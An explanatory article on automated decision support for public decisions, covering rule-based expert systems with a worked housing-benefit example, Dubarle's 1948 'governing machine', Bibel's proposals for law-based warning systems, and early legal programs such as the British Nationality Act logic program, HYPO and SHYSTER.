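# Automated decision support for economic, political and legal decisions

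## What a knowledge-based system is, and which decisions are at issue

Automated decision support is the use of computer programs to advise on decisions that people would otherwise make by judgement alone. Banks use such programs to assess loan applications, and public authorities use them for benefits and taxes. Since 1948, scientists have proposed that machines holding large stores of expert knowledge could give economic, political and legal decisions a rational basis. Much of the early work toward this goal was on one kind of program, the knowledge-based system.

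A knowledge-based system is a program that stores knowledge about a field explicitly and draws conclusions from it. When the knowledge comes from experts, the program is usually called an expert system. In *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, a paper that grew out of a 1990 report to the Council of Europe, Susskind says the aim is to make scarce expertise more widely available. He treats expert systems as the more powerful knowledge-based systems because they hold expertise as well as knowledge, but then uses one name for both kinds.

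A knowledge-based system has two main parts. The knowledge base stores the facts and rules from which the system reasons, and the inference engine applies the rules to the facts of a case to derive a conclusion. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, adds a component for taking in new knowledge, a user interface, and a module that explains the conclusion to the user. A knowledge-based system keeps its rules separate from the instructions that tell the machine what to do next, in a form that someone who knows the field can read and correct. An ordinary payroll program contains rules too, but its programmer has usually written them into those instructions.

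Filling the knowledge base, called knowledge acquisition, means getting knowledge from experts, texts or data into a form the system can use. Researchers usually begin with a prototype, a small working system that shows a method is possible, generally in one narrow field.

### A housing benefit in three rules

Suppose a country pays a housing benefit under a short law. Tenants qualify if they live in the home they rent, their household income is below 2,000 euros a month, and the rent is reasonable. The only exception is that nobody gets the benefit for a home that belongs to a close relative. A knowledge base for this law might look like this.

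```
Rule 1   a person is entitled to housing benefit
         if  the person rents the home he or she lives in
         and the household's monthly income is below 2,000 euros
         and the rent is reasonable
         and not [the person rents from a close relative]

Rule 2   an amount is the household's monthly income
         if  it is the sum of the monthly earnings
             of all adults living in the home

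Rule 3   a person rents from a close relative
         if  the landlord is the person's parent, child,
             brother or sister
```

The pattern comes from *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), which expresses a citizenship statute as rules, each with one conclusion and any number of conditions. An exception becomes a "not" condition at the end of the general rule, as in rule 1.

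Now take a claimant. Ruth rents a flat for 780 euros a month. She earns 1,250 euros, and her grown-up son, who lives with her, earns 500. A housing officer enters the question whether Ruth is entitled to the benefit, and the inference engine goes to work:

1. It searches for a rule whose conclusion matches the question, which is rule 1, and takes the conditions in order. No rule settles whether Ruth rents the home she lives in, and the file holds no fact about it, so the question appears on the officer's screen. The officer answers yes.
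2. The income condition leads to rule 2. The officer enters the adults in the home and their earnings, the program adds 1,250 and 500, and 1,750 is below 2,000. The condition holds.
3. No rule defines a reasonable rent. The program assumes that the rent is reasonable and carries the assumption forward into the answer.
4. For the exception, the engine searches for a proof that Ruth does rent from a close relative. Rule 3 leads to a question about the landlord, a Mr Dahl, who is no relation. The search fails, and the engine counts the "not" condition as met.

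The answer, with the explanation that the officer can call up, reads:

```
Ruth is entitled to housing benefit, if her rent is reasonable.

This follows from rule 1, because
  Ruth rents the home she lives in        officer's answer
  household income is below 2,000 euros   rule 2: 1,250 + 500 = 1,750
  the rent of 780 euros is reasonable     ASSUMED, no rule defines this
  Ruth does not rent from a relative      rule 3: no such relation shown
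```

Working from the conclusion back to its conditions, as here, is called backward chaining. An engine can also chain forward, starting from the facts on file and applying every rule that fits until no new conclusions follow.

The explanation is a printout of the steps that produced the answer, so a lawyer who knows that only half of a grown-up child's wages should count can see that rule 2 is wrong. The program that Sergot and colleagues used could also give explanations during the consultation. When asked about the son's wages, an officer could type "why" and see the rule being applied. Neither kind of explanation gives the reasons for the rules themselves, so Ruth can't learn from the printout why the ceiling is 2,000 euros and not 2,300.

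Steps 3 and 4 both involve an assumption. In step 4 the engine treats a failure to prove something as proof of the opposite. Sergot and colleagues consider this sound only where one may assume that whatever is not known is false. If the officer leaves the landlord's name blank, Ruth's claim succeeds. If the drafter had made it a positive condition that the landlord be unrelated to the tenant, the claim would have failed because of the same blank.

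The word "reasonable" in step 3 has open texture, which means that nothing settles in advance how it applies to some cases. Critics have made this an objection to the whole approach. The simplest treatment is to give a qualified answer, as Sergot and colleagues did for the phrase "good character" in their statute. Alternatively, the officer could supply a judgement, or the knowledge base could hold a rule of thumb drawn from earlier cases, for instance that a rent is reasonable if it does not exceed the district median for homes of that size. Such a rule always gives a definite answer, even when that answer is wrong. For example, the rent for a wheelchair user's adapted flat may exceed the median and still be reasonable.

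The same rules can serve other purposes. Susskind distinguishes diagnostic systems, which draw a conclusion from the facts of a case, from planning systems, which start from a desired outcome and search for facts that would justify it. Ruth's son might ask how much more he can earn before his mother loses the benefit. Under the rules above, she keeps it if his earnings rise by less than 250 euros a month.

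The rules for real benefits are much longer. Merigoux (2022) reports that his team turned 106 pages of statute and regulation on French housing benefit into 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer worked as a pair for 50 hours, and legal research and assorted programming took another 120 hours, for a total of one and a half to two person-months. The team used Catala, a programming language made for legislation. *Catala* (2021) reports that the language's designers had earlier coded French family benefits, which rest on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, and found a discrepancy between their version and an existing program for the same benefit. The method is still in use. *DueList* (2026), a paper on the automatic checking of formulas about lists, takes test problems from Catala programs, including the income brackets for French housing benefit.

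Writing a law as rules also involves choices that are easy to miss. *Rules, Computation and Politics* uses the text of the law to reconstruct the program that calculates French housing benefit, because the researchers could not get access to the program itself. They also met the officials who had drafted the law. The paper identifies three kinds of small, unnoticed choice by developers, which it calls imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. The invented rules above also contain such choices. Rule 2 counts earnings but leaves out pensions and interest, and Rule 3 has no place for a grandmother or a stepfather. The law as described above does not address either point, so whoever typed the rules made these choices.

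### Rules, statistical models and language models

Written rules are only one source of machine advice. A rule program takes a set of rules that people have written and the facts of a case, and produces a conclusion that follows from them, along with its derivation.

A statistical model starts from past cases. Its builders might take 50,000 old housing files, each with the particulars of a household and the office's decision, and fit a formula that links the two. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe this as learning from labelled data. The formula then uses Ruth's particulars to calculate, say, a 91 percent chance of a grant. Credit scores work in a similar way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), described the underlying assumption that a person placed in a group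 with comparable characteristics will probably behave as others in the group did. Ruth's 91 percent is a forecast of what the office would do, which may differ from what the law entitles her to. If officers used to turn away tenants with grown-up sons too readily, the formula will reproduce that pattern.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. Its knowledge is not stored in separate rules. A user gives it a question, perhaps with Ruth's lease and the wording of the law, and it writes an answer in ordinary language. A current model would very probably get Ruth's case right and set out much the same four steps. But while the rule program's printout is a record of the computation, the reasons a language model gives are more generated text, which may or may not match what led to the answer. Hila goes further and argues that language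 models reliably pass on information whose grounds other people have established, without having those grounds themselves. Even if one doubts that argument, an official who finds a mistake has no rule 2 to open and correct.

Offices can combine all of these. For example, a language model might extract figures from the lease and the payslips and pass them to a rule program. An error is then most likely to occur when the model extracts the figures.

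The label "AI" is a poor guide to the differences. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission counts expert systems that infer from encoded knowledge as AI under the European Union's AI Act, but excludes programs that only execute fixed instructions written by people. Ruth's three rules are close to the boundary between the two, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically.

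### Advice and decision

The same program can be used in different ways in an office. In decision support, the system gives advice or analysis and a person makes the decision. The officer reads the printout, considers whether 780 euros is a reasonable rent for that flat, perhaps telephones Mr Dahl, and signs. Susskind had this use in mind when he wrote that a legal expert system should be an "intelligent assistant" to a legally informed person, because it could reason from rules but not from principle, policy or purpose.

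An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the case. For example, a payment starts or a refusal letter goes out overnight. A conditional answer is useless here because nobody will check whether the condition is met, so somebody must already have replaced a word like "reasonable" with a figure.

British law has specific rules for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Since 5 February 2026, it has permitted these decisions subject to safeguards, replacing a general prohibition, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the rules cover decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Automated decision making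 ICO consults on guidance*. Another law firm's note, Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, says that human review takes a decision outside the rules if the reviewer has discretion to alter the result, but not if the reviewer merely rubber-stamps it.

That leaves advice that people follow so routinely that it settles the outcome, which was the subject of the CJEU's judgment. A bank had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases", and on that basis the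 CJEU held that producing the score was itself such a decision. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score was produced.

The ruling depends on how much the banks relied on the score. If they had often disregarded it, the score would have been only advice. Australian rules partly avoid the question of whether a score is a decision or advice, because the duties covered in OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) apply to organisations whose programs "make or inform" significant decisions.

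Delegation means letting a system make a decision, either in law or in practice. A parliament can delegate openly by statute, while an overworked office can do so out of habit, encouraged by automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should have led them to correct it.

### Legal, economic and political decisions

Ruth's claim calls for a legal decision, one that applies general norms to a particular case. The people who wrote the norms did not know the case. Often this does no harm, since comparing 1,750 with 2,000 requires no interpretation. It causes difficulty when a word like "reasonable" has to be applied to a flat the drafters never imagined, or when two provisions support different outcomes.

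Economic decisions allocate resources under uncertainty. Suppose the housing ministry considers raising the income ceiling to 2,200 euros. It has to predict how many more tenants will claim in response, and how far landlords will raise rents once they know that the state will help to pay. A typical expert-system rule for business, given by Hila, is to decrease production by a certain amount if profits fall below a certain threshold. Any machine can apply this rule, but choosing the threshold and the amount is hard because it requires a forecast.

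Political decisions involve choosing among ends that people disagree about. Two members of parliament may accept the same forecast of rents and claims and still vote on opposite sides, because one would rather spend the money on hospitals. Better knowledge can help them foresee the consequences of a vote, but it cannot determine which ends they should prefer. Here legitimacy, the right to make decisions that others are bound to accept, matters as well as the skill to make them well. In a small example from the British statute, one clause let a minister relax a time limit in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues left this choice to the minister by coding the clause as an additional rule that applies only if the minister decides that it should.

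Most public decisions mix legal, economic and political elements, often in choices that look technical. An analyst who codes "reasonable rent" as the district median has interpreted a statute. That choice also affects the ministry's budget, may affect rents, and determines which tenants the state will help.

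## The proposal to put public decisions on rational grounds

On 28 December 1948, the French newspaper *Le Monde* published an article on cybernetics, a new American science of control and communication in animals and machines, under a headline about a step toward the "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. The author, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic, was writing about Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, published two months earlier. Triclot points out in *La machine à gouverner* (2010) that hardly any machine in the world at that time deserved to be called a computer, and none in France did. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group that opposes the kind of society Dubarle describes, reprinted his text in *Règne machinal* (2021).

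### Government as a game with unfinished rules

Dubarle began with the new calculators, one of which could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land. A skilled human needed at least two days. He grouped the calculators with devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns by predicting where a pilot would fly, a possible machine for running a postal cheque office, and a chess machine that would never miss a mate in three moves. All of these gathered information and processed it to produce a result, which could be a decision as well as a piece of knowledge.

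He then imagined a machine for government that would collect figures on production and markets and calculate how the situation would probably develop, given the average psychology of the population and the measures open to the government. He even imagined an apparatus that covered all the political decisions of a state, or of a single government for the whole planet. He thought it might make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians and their institutions, "for good or ill, who knows".

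Dubarle had two reasons for thinking this possible in theory. The first was that human affairs allow only estimates of probability, and the anti-aircraft predictor already used probabilities to predict the movements of a pilot who knew he was under fire. The second was that the chess machine offered a model for choosing the best decision. To get from chess to government, he relied on game theory, in which the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed situations where each player's best move depends on what the others do. Dubarle thought that government was a game of this kind with many players and a great deal of data, and that a state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every field and the only one that coordinated all the partial decisions. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would not need violence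 to bring this about because it would only be playing the game better than they did.

But the game is "incompletely regulated". Unlike the rules of chess, which stay fixed throughout a match, some rules of government are undefined and all of them can change, because play creates new material situations and because the players react to the results they see. Suppose a ministry raises housing benefit based on a forecast of rents. Landlords may then start to set their rents by the new benefit rates, so that the forecast no longer describes the market. Dubarle's own example was the previous month's American presidential election, which Harry Truman won after Gallup's polls had pointed to his defeat. This example is ambiguous, since a poll can also be wrong because the pollsters asked the wrong people or stopped asking too early.

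As far as Dubarle could judge, only two conditions would make the machine's forecasts stable. One was that most players be sufficiently unaware of what was going on. Informed players could then exploit them, and might organise ways to keep the public unaware. The other was that people be willing to rely on one or a few leaders of the game, who would be arbitrarily privileged for the sake of stability. Either condition would stabilise the forecasts, because people who know nothing of a forecast cannot react to it, and people who have agreed to follow a leader react as planned. Both conditions appalled Dubarle. He foresaw a world state where deliberate injustice was the only possible condition of the "statistical happiness" of the masses, and thought Hobbes's *Leviathan*, with its all-powerful sovereign, a pleasant joke by comparison.

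Wiener later discussed the article and saw the danger in the people who would use such machines. Dubarle himself soon became less alarmed. According to Triclot, he wrote in the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the resources for scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was still time to think about it.

### Forecasts that the public can read

Dubarle concluded too quickly that only ignorance or obedience could stabilise a forecast. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, along with Herbert Simon, found that a forecast can also come true if it allows for how people will react to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out this idea in its simplest form. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. Let ŷ be a published forecast of some quantity between 0 and 1,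 such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(ŷ) be the candidate's actual share after voters have read the forecast. The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ).

Suppose some of the candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that a published forecast ŷ leads to a vote share of R(ŷ) = 0.78 − 0.5ŷ. If a pollster publishes 56 percent, the candidate gets 50 percent and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes 52 percent, the candidate gets 52 percent.

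If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, there is always a forecast that comes true. On a graph of the result against the forecast, a forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal line on which the two are equal. R(0) cannot be less than 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. R(1) cannot be more than 1, so it ends on or below it. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. The argument fails if R jumps. For example, if voters care only about who is ahead, the candidate might get 48 percent after any forecast of 50 percent or more and 53 percent after any lower one, so no published forecast would be right.

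*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) does not assume continuity. It proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the forecasts influence the outcomes. Accuracy here is statistical, so individual forecasts can still be wrong. The proof covers cases in which a forecast changes the outcome but not the data it was based on. Economic forecasts often change those data too, because they move prices and incomes. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a model of a whole exchange economy, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

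Part of Dubarle's worry therefore remains. To publish 52 percent, the pollster has to know R, and in a game whose rules keep changing, R will change too. Some situations also have more than one forecast that would come true if announced. If savers hear that a bank is safe, they leave their money there and it survives. If they hear that it will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A government would be right whichever outcome it announced, so it can't choose between them on grounds of accuracy.

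### Bibel's argument in five premises

Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist then working in Canada, hoped for something like the governing machine that Dubarle had dreaded forty years earlier. Most of his essay *The Technological Change of Reality* (1988) weighs the dangers of technology against its benefits, but a few pages contain an argument for using machines to fix the way people make decisions. The argument has five premises.

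1. Human actions now have global effects, while human motives have remained local. Everyone, from "Joe Soap" to the President of the United States, thinks first of himself and then of his family. This worked well enough as long as effects were local too, because misconduct came back on the person responsible. Now it hardly ever does.
2. Law once restored some of this feedback. It no longer does so adequately, because individuals cannot cope with the mass of regulations.
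3. A system based on the law could draw people's attention to the harmful side of what they are doing, with explanations, at the moment when they decide.
4. Researchers can already connect general rules with individual cases in "toy worlds", small artificial settings where the programmer has specified everything that matters. They could enlarge the technique to fit the real world.
5. A machine would arrive at a worldwide system of law, and carry it out, sooner than people alone. People would again pursue their own interests, so a system in their hands would have little credibility.

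As an alternative, Bibel considered removing the inherited dispositions that make people act for themselves and their relatives. He rejected the idea because people without any of them would no longer be human, and he could not see which ones to remove or how.

Bibel's example of a global danger was the destruction of the ozone layer. Scientists had known for years that certain chemicals accumulate in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, that ozone absorbs certain rays, and that these rays damage health. It follows that using the chemicals damages health. Only the extent of the damage was uncertain, and many governments used that uncertainty to justify carrying on. Bibel blamed human nature combined with complex and rigid social systems.

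The example does not suit Bibel's remedy very well. These governments had the facts and did too little, so a machine that repeated the facts would have given them no new information. A villager who fouls the well has to drink from it, but if other people drink the water instead, a warning that it is foul does not change the culprit's motives. Governments also acted without such a machine when they signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before the date on Bibel's essay. Under that treaty, they went on to phase out most of the chemicals concerned.

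Bibel treats the overload of regulation as a "purely" technical problem of information. Merigoux, whose team coded the French housing benefit, has criticised this way of thinking in the field of AI and law. The target is a 2015 white paper on the research of Stanford University's centre for legal informatics. The white paper starts from a real difficulty, that complex laws are bad for compliance, efficiency and trust, but goes straight to a technical solution without considering how lawyers and the people subject to the law deal with complexity. The criticism applies to Bibel too. A café owner who has never read the hygiene regulations may still comply with most of them, because an inspector, a supplier and the previous owner have told her what to do. If so, she already gets some feedback from the law, and a warning system would have to improve on that.

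If a purchasing manager were about to order a coolant for a cold store, the system would compare the order with the norms it holds and warn her which of them the purchase would breach and what harm it would do. Bibel calls this jurisdiction that "accompanies the decision", unlike a court's judgment, which comes later. The phrase leaves it unclear whether the manager could still place the order. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that automatic decisions should be ruled out entirely where an error could endanger the world, as when a software fault sets off a nuclear exchange. In describing the system itself, he mentions only warnings and explanations. He is therefore best read as proposing decision support, at least to begin with.

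Ordinary tax software already does some of this. Stanford Law School (2025) uses the term "compliance management" for systems that assess, facilitate or enforce compliance with rules, and gives TurboTax as an example. Millions of Americans enter their figures each year, and the program calculates the tax they owe and fills in the forms. However, a tax return reports earning and spending that have already happened, so most of this advice comes too late to be what Bibel wanted.

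Bibel acknowledged that carrying the technique over from toy worlds to the real one would be hard, and that with the technology of 1988 the idea was more or less an illusion. He still expected researchers to achieve it to a useful degree in the foreseeable future.

The political difficulty is at least as large. A warning system for global harms needs a worldwide law, which requires agreement on worldwide aims. Bibel suggested that people might agree fairly easily if each of them could see what the law would do in their own situation. That might be true for many people, but showing people their interests more clearly will produce agreement only where those interests coincide. The owner of a coal mine, for example, might correctly see that the law would ruin him.

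### Why some systems grow rigid

A system that holds the law has to change when the law does. Bibel thought conventional software would handle such changes badly, and compared it with an office to explain why.

Bibel pictured a network of nodes, each of which performs certain fixed operations on a file and then passes it to the next. A node may be a piece of program or an official with a particular responsibility. Bibel called such a system executive because it contains instructions for carrying out tasks. To change it, somebody has to find every node that the change affects, which may be thousands in a large system, and give each one new instructions. People make mistakes, the system works poorly until they find them, and those in charge learn to avoid changes altogether. Bibel named this condition "executive sclerosis" and thought that it afflicted administrations and whole societies as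 well as computers. It is worst where officials and computers work together, since each change then requires both retraining and reprogramming.

Triclot describes how Louis Couffignal, who directed the mechanical computing laboratory of France's national research organisation, designed a calculating machine modelled on an office of human calculators, with several operations running at the same time. The machine had no stored program, and the project failed in 1952.

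A legislative system, in Bibel's sense, stores norms together with descriptions of what each node is and can do. An interpretation mechanism uses these to determine what should happen in a particular case. One amends the system by replacing a norm or a description and leaving the rest unchanged.

Suppose parliament raises the income ceiling in the housing benefit example from 2,000 to 2,200 euros. In an executive system, the old figure might appear in the check on the application form, the calculation program, the template for refusal letters and the manual for new staff. If somebody forgets to update the form, it will turn away tenants with an income of 2,100 euros before their applications reach the calculation program. In a legislative system, the figure is only in rule 1. Once one person changes it there, every conclusion and explanation uses 2,200.

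This advantage is real and doesn't depend on Bibel's hopes for a worldwide law, but it is easy to overstate, because a small change in the text can have large effects. Suppose the country also pays a heating allowance to households with a monthly income below 1,600 euros, and the drafter saved work by reusing the definition of income in rule 2. Parliament now decides that only half of an adult child's wages should count toward housing benefit, and somebody amends rule 2 accordingly. Ruth's counted household income falls from 1,750 euros to 1,500, and she becomes entitled to a heating allowance that nobody voted to give her. In an executive system, the two benefits would probably have had separate calculations, and the heating allowance would have stayed as it was. Anyone who amends a shared norm therefore has to check everything that depends on it.

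Bibel also expects a lot from the interpretation mechanism, which he compares to a good company lawyer who reconciles rigid regulations with the firm's capacities and targets and derives concrete action from them. The inference engine in Ruth's case only matched conditions with facts. If two norms conflict, or a target can't be met under existing regulations, a lawyer decides what has to give way, and matching alone cannot do that.

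A more recent movement, Rules as Code, is defined in a passage quoted by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, as the process of drafting legislation, regulation and policy in languages that computers can read and use. An OECD working paper that adopts this definition describes the movement as a fundamental transformation of how governments make, apply and revise rules. If drafters wrote every law this way, amending a statute would also amend the program, and nobody would have to translate the change afterwards. This comes close to Bibel's legislative system, without his claim that the machine would be more credible than the people who run it.

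### From crises to clearer disputes

In 2012 Bibel restated his hopes on a larger scale in a lecture, *Artificial Intelligence in a Historical Perspective*. Its slides present a "zusean vision", named after Konrad Zuse, whom Bibel credits with the first computer in 1941. The lecture's central thesis is that humanity can cope with global warming, the financial crisis, famine, disease and war only by completing the step that began with the foundation of AI. The essay proposed a store of norms and a system of warnings, but the lecture calls for rational artificial agents of superhuman intelligence. Bibel says these agents should not simulate human intelligence, which he calls "often irrational".

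The word "only" makes this a stronger claim than anything in the 1988 essay, and the slides include no argument for it. They mention war and famine but don't specify which decisions the agents would make or advise on, or what the agents would aim at. Someone might accept that people reason badly about wars and still think that wars have other causes, such as two governments wanting the same territory when each has correctly calculated what it is worth to them.

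Bibel's *On a Scientific Discipline (Once) Named AI* (2018) is more modest and more useful. It is mainly about the division of AI research among too many disciplines, but it also discusses politics, law and the economy. Bibel argues that many personal and political disputes arise because the parties have limited and uncertain knowledge, and each jumps to a different solution based on what they happen to know. An AI system might show them where their assumptions and preferences differ, and even that could substantially improve their understanding of each other.

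Suppose two members of parliament disagree about the higher income ceiling. The first expects landlords to take 60 of every 100 euros of extra benefit by raising rents, and the second expects them to take 10. A system could ask the first how she would vote if the figure were 10. If she would then support the increase, the two disagree about a fact, and a study of rents may resolve the disagreement. If she would still oppose it, they disagree about what they want, which a study of rents can't settle. Unlike Dubarle's machine, which would have beaten both of them at the game, this system leaves the vote to them. However, politicians sometimes agree on a vague text because a clear one would divide them, so a system that exposed every difference could make some compromises harder to reach.

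Bibel writes that law claims responsibility for resolving disputes but badly lacks the precision that AI offers. He treats imprecision as a defect. It often is, but the precise rule about the district median would have ruled out the wheelchair user's adapted flat.

He argues that AI systems are changing the structure of markets, so societies need new rules for distributing the profits fairly. He wants AI experts on the committees that advise governments on such questions, which he says consist mostly of politicians, theologians and philosophers, but he does not propose that a machine write the rules. He also calls for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

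### What "rational grounds" can mean

Bibel's premises rely on different ideas of what makes a decision rational. One is consistency, which requires a decision to follow from stated premises and not contradict other decisions made from the same premises. Consistency is worth having, but it is a weak requirement. For example, a housing office with an income ceiling of 20 euros could refuse almost every applicant and still be consistent.

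A decision may also be an efficient means to a given goal. If the goal is to keep poor tenants in their homes, a ceiling of 20 euros is absurd. We need forecasts to tell whether 2,200 euros would serve the goal better than 2,000, so judging efficiency requires knowledge of the world as well as logic.

Finally, a decision may serve ends that are worth what people have to give up for them. Forecasts alone cannot settle whether they are, for example in a choice between housing benefit and hospitals. Philosophers disagree about how far reason can settle it.

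Dubarle's machine would reason without error and find the best means to the state's ends, yet he thought the resulting world would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

| Bibel's premise | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Effects are global and motives local | Well-chosen ends | An act counts as misconduct only by some standard of what is good for the world |
| People cannot cope with the regulations | Consistent reasoning | They lack a way to derive what existing law requires of them |
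| A warning at the moment of decision would help | Consistent reasoning and efficient means | The warning has to follow from the law, and it has to reduce the harm |
| The technique can outgrow toy worlds | Consistent reasoning and efficient means | Many more rules have to fit together, and real consequences call for forecasts |
| A machine would be more credible | Consistent reasoning to apply a world law, well-chosen ends to arrive at one | Applying a law takes its aims as given, while making one involves choosing them |

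Bibel's proposal depends most on the premise about credibility, because he expected the machine to help bring about the worldwide law as well as carry it out. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Guenther raises a difficulty based on the work of the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who defined a norm as the meaning of certain human acts directed at other people's behaviour. Guenther argues that the more lawmakers use AI to form a norm, the less human intention determines it, and that they could eventually entrust legislation to AI entirely. On Kelsen's definition, a code produced this way would not consist of norms until people acted to adopt it, and its credibility would then depend partly on those people and their interests after all.

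Researchers can test much of Bibel's argument. They can ask people about the regulations that apply to them and compare the answers with the text. They can give a warning to one group of decision-makers but not another, and see whether the first group does less harm. Testing whether the technique works beyond toy worlds requires building larger systems and counting the errors and hours of work, and the prototypes of the following decades are a start on this.

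Only part of the premise about motives and effects can be tested. Measurements can show how far the harm from a coolant travels, and experiments can show how much people will give up for strangers, but neither can establish how much they ought to give up. Surveys can test a machine's credibility by measuring whether people trust it more than an official, and an audit can check whether its decisions favour anybody, including its owner, but neither can determine what a worldwide law should aim at.

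## What small legal systems showed

Bibel expected researchers to extend methods from toy worlds until they worked in the real one. Law was a natural field in which to try this because so much legal knowledge is already written down. From 1983 to the late 1990s, researchers in Britain, the United States and Australia built small legal systems. They described in detail how the programs worked but seldom measured whether using them made anyone better off.

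### A citizenship act in 500 rules

The best-known of these systems began as a summer's work. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules, with no legal expert to help her. Sergot and colleagues had chosen the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and so new that there was no case law on it. Section 1(1) gives citizenship to a child born in the United Kingdom if either parent is a British citizen or is settled there. In slightly reworded form, the rules for it are:

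```
a child becomes a British citizen at birth, under section 1(1)
   if  the birth took place in the United Kingdom
   and the Act was in force on the day of the birth
   and the child had a qualifying parent on that day

a child has a qualifying parent on a given day
   if  a parent is a British citizen on that day

a child has a qualifying parent on a given day
   if  a parent is settled in the United Kingdom on that day
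```

The first version of the main rule concluded only that the child was a citizen. But section 1(3) lets some children register as citizens if they don't already qualify under section 1(1) or 1(2), so the program also had to record when and under which section a child had become a citizen. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry after the birth. Under the Act, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, so he could become a parent years after a child was born. The team had to attach a date to parenthood and change every rule that mentioned a parent.

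The rule on abandoned babies was harder to handle. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows the contrary. If nobody knows who the parents are, the inference engine can't prove that either of them qualifies and, as with Ruth's landlord, treats this failure as proof that neither does. It therefore treats the presumption as rebutted and refuses citizenship to the very children the section protects. The team worked around this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status, but only after both parents had been identified. They also found that the Act has no provision for cases where the parents turn up later and neither of them qualified, which removes the ground for the child's citizenship.

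The whole translation came to about 500 rules. The team's microcomputer had too little memory for all of them, so the program that ran held about 150, on how people acquire citizenship. In a sample session, a user enters a query about whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen in January 1984. The program prompts the user for Peter's place of birth and his father's identity and status, then confirms that Peter was a citizen under section 1(1).

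Sergot and colleagues tried the program on a limited number of real and invented people. They didn't publish an error rate or compare its answers with those of officials, and they never meant it for use on real applications. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022) therefore describes it as a proof of concept. In January 1984 the team showed it to Home Office officials who had worked on the Act, and they discussed using such programs while drafting a law. This may be the project's most practical idea, because a drafter who learns of the gap about abandoned babies before the vote can still close it.

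### Arguments from earlier cases

Much of the law in English-speaking countries comes from earlier judgments, which are harder to turn into rules than statutes are. In the 1980s, Kevin Ashley developed HYPO, a program that constructs arguments from such judgments, for his doctorate under Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts. HYPO covers American trade secret law. A firm that sues over a stolen secret has to show that the information was valuable, that the firm made reasonable efforts to protect it, and that the other side misused it or got it by dubious means.

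HYPO holds 33 cases and compares them on 13 dimensions. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* describes these dimensions as legally relevant aspects of a case that can favour one side more or less strongly. On the disclosure dimension, for example, a firm's claim is weaker the more outsiders it has told. Typically only four or five dimensions apply to any one case. Dimensions are useful because cases that look quite different can raise the same legal point. Courts have treated an elevator and a coffee urn as alike, for instance, because both were dangerous but didn't look it.

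For a new dispute, HYPO first finds the closest precedents. One precedent is closer than another only if it shares every dimension that the other shares with the new case, and at least one more. A higher count isn't enough. HYPO then builds an argument in three steps. Bench-Capon illustrates them with *USM v Marson*, a 1979 Massachusetts case about the manufacture of blind rivets:

1. For USM, the plaintiff, HYPO cites *Space Aero v Darling*. The plaintiff won that case, and it shares three dimensions with the new one.
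2. For the defendant, it points out that USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, while the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not. It adds two cases that defendants won, *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*. *Automated Systems* shares only two dimensions with the new case, but they are not both among the three that *Space Aero* shares, so neither precedent counts as closer.
3. For USM again, it can distinguish the defendant's two cases, stress USM's strong points, and look for a plaintiff who had disclosed just as much and still won.

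HYPO generates arguments but doesn't pick a winner, so it has no success rate. It can be judged on whether a lawyer would recognise its arguments as good ones. Bench-Capon calls it the most influential project in AI and law, and a successor, CATO, used its methods to teach law students. There seems to be no evidence on whether HYPO ever affected a real dispute.

SHYSTER, which James Popple wrote for his doctorate at the Australian National University in 1993, does predict results. A legal expert first lists the leading cases in an area and the attributes that matter. The program gives each attribute a weight, calculates how far the new case is from each leading case, and predicts the same result as in the nearest one. Popple tested it on four areas of Australian law: a question about wrongfully held goods, the authorisation of copyright infringement, the difference between employees and contractors,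 and the duty of officials to give people a fair hearing. In a test on the British litigation over Amstrad's twin-deck cassette recorders, which made it easy to copy tapes, SHYSTER reached the same result as the House of Lords, that Amstrad had not authorised its customers' infringements.

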